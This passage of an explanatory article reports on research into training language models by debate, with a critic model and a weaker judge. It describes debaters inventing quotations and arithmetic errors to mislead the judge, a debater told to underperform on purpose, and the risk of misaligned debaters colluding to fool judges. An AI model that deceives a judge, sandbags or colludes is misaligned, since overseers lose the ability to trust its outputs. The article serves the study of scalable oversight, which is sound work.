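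Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at persuading a judge carries over to new questions more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a debater may be able to exploit the same weakness in a judge on many questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model could learn to use a trick widely from even a few questions that reward it.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues' main experiment tested whether Bob could prevent this. The debaters were versions of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The judge solved about 67% of the test problems on its own. Alice began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

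When Alice trained alone, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob as critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training alone and training on correct answers. The judge's agreement with the truth also declined much more slowly with a critic.

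The gain in peak accuracy is small. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The lack of a later decline matters more, because developers would use debate on tasks where they don't have the answers, so they couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and stop training there. The comparison covers three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with correct answers as the reward.

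Debate also did better than two ways of training Alice alone. In one, the judge picked the better of two of her solutions. In the other, she had to write in short numbered steps. Both methods did worse than the ordinary version without a critic. In preliminary tests where Bob was a fixed model that didn't learn alongside Alice, some debates also did worse than the ordinary version or no better.

A second round, in which Alice replies to Bob's critique, helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. This judge was most reliable with the reply, less reliable with only Bob's critique, and least reliable with neither. With the reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the stronger judge and a critique. The reply made no difference in preliminary tests with the stronger judge.

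### Bob can exploit the judge too

These results don't show that training reached the honest play that the theorems assume. The game consisted of only a solution and a critique, sometimes followed by one reply, and didn't break a claim down to a question the judge could settle. Against the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, she wrote in capital letters and made accusations. Her first answers still improved despite these tactics.

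Kenton and colleagues accept some of this because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case he can, whatever the truth. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward depended on Alice losing.

Bob's tactics still matter if they stop the judge from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before writing his attack. In preliminary runs with no length limit, his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers prevented this by penalizing critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think current models will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players. But even a 150-word limit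 can prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

Wells and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss. They trained Qwen3-30B debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms, and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems that Kenton and colleagues used left more room for improvement.

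Alice can keep learning under a badly misled judge if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the rates fall to 20% and 5% after Bob learns to bluster. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still earns Alice four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. She stops learning only when the two rates are equal, and she learns to favor wrong solutions if Bob's attacks push the rate for correct ones below the rate for wrong ones.

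### What if the debaters don't want to win?

Debaters learn to win through training only if they try winning moves. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes revealing that she was supposed to be wrong. Training gradually overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at a level similar to that of an Alice with ordinary instructions. This happened with and without a critic, though accuracy held up better with one.

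Bob received a similar instruction, to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. At first he was vague, and he often missed Alice's obvious mistakes or accepted flawed mathematics. Later in training, with the weakened judge, he made up arithmetic errors, and the judge believed him. Alice's accuracy still improved, because solving the problem remained her easiest way to earn reward.

An instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a tendency learned in earlier training. In experiments with small models, Jason Brown, Nathalie Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that training was slower to remove deliberate underperformance when judges were weaker or debates were longer. Kenton and colleagues add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try their hardest to win. They hope to start with models that don't yet collude and use training to prevent them from starting. Two already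 misaligned models could instead agree to fool the judge.

Debaters that try to win and report honestly may still have other aims. Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that honest play within the rules can leave room to pursue them.
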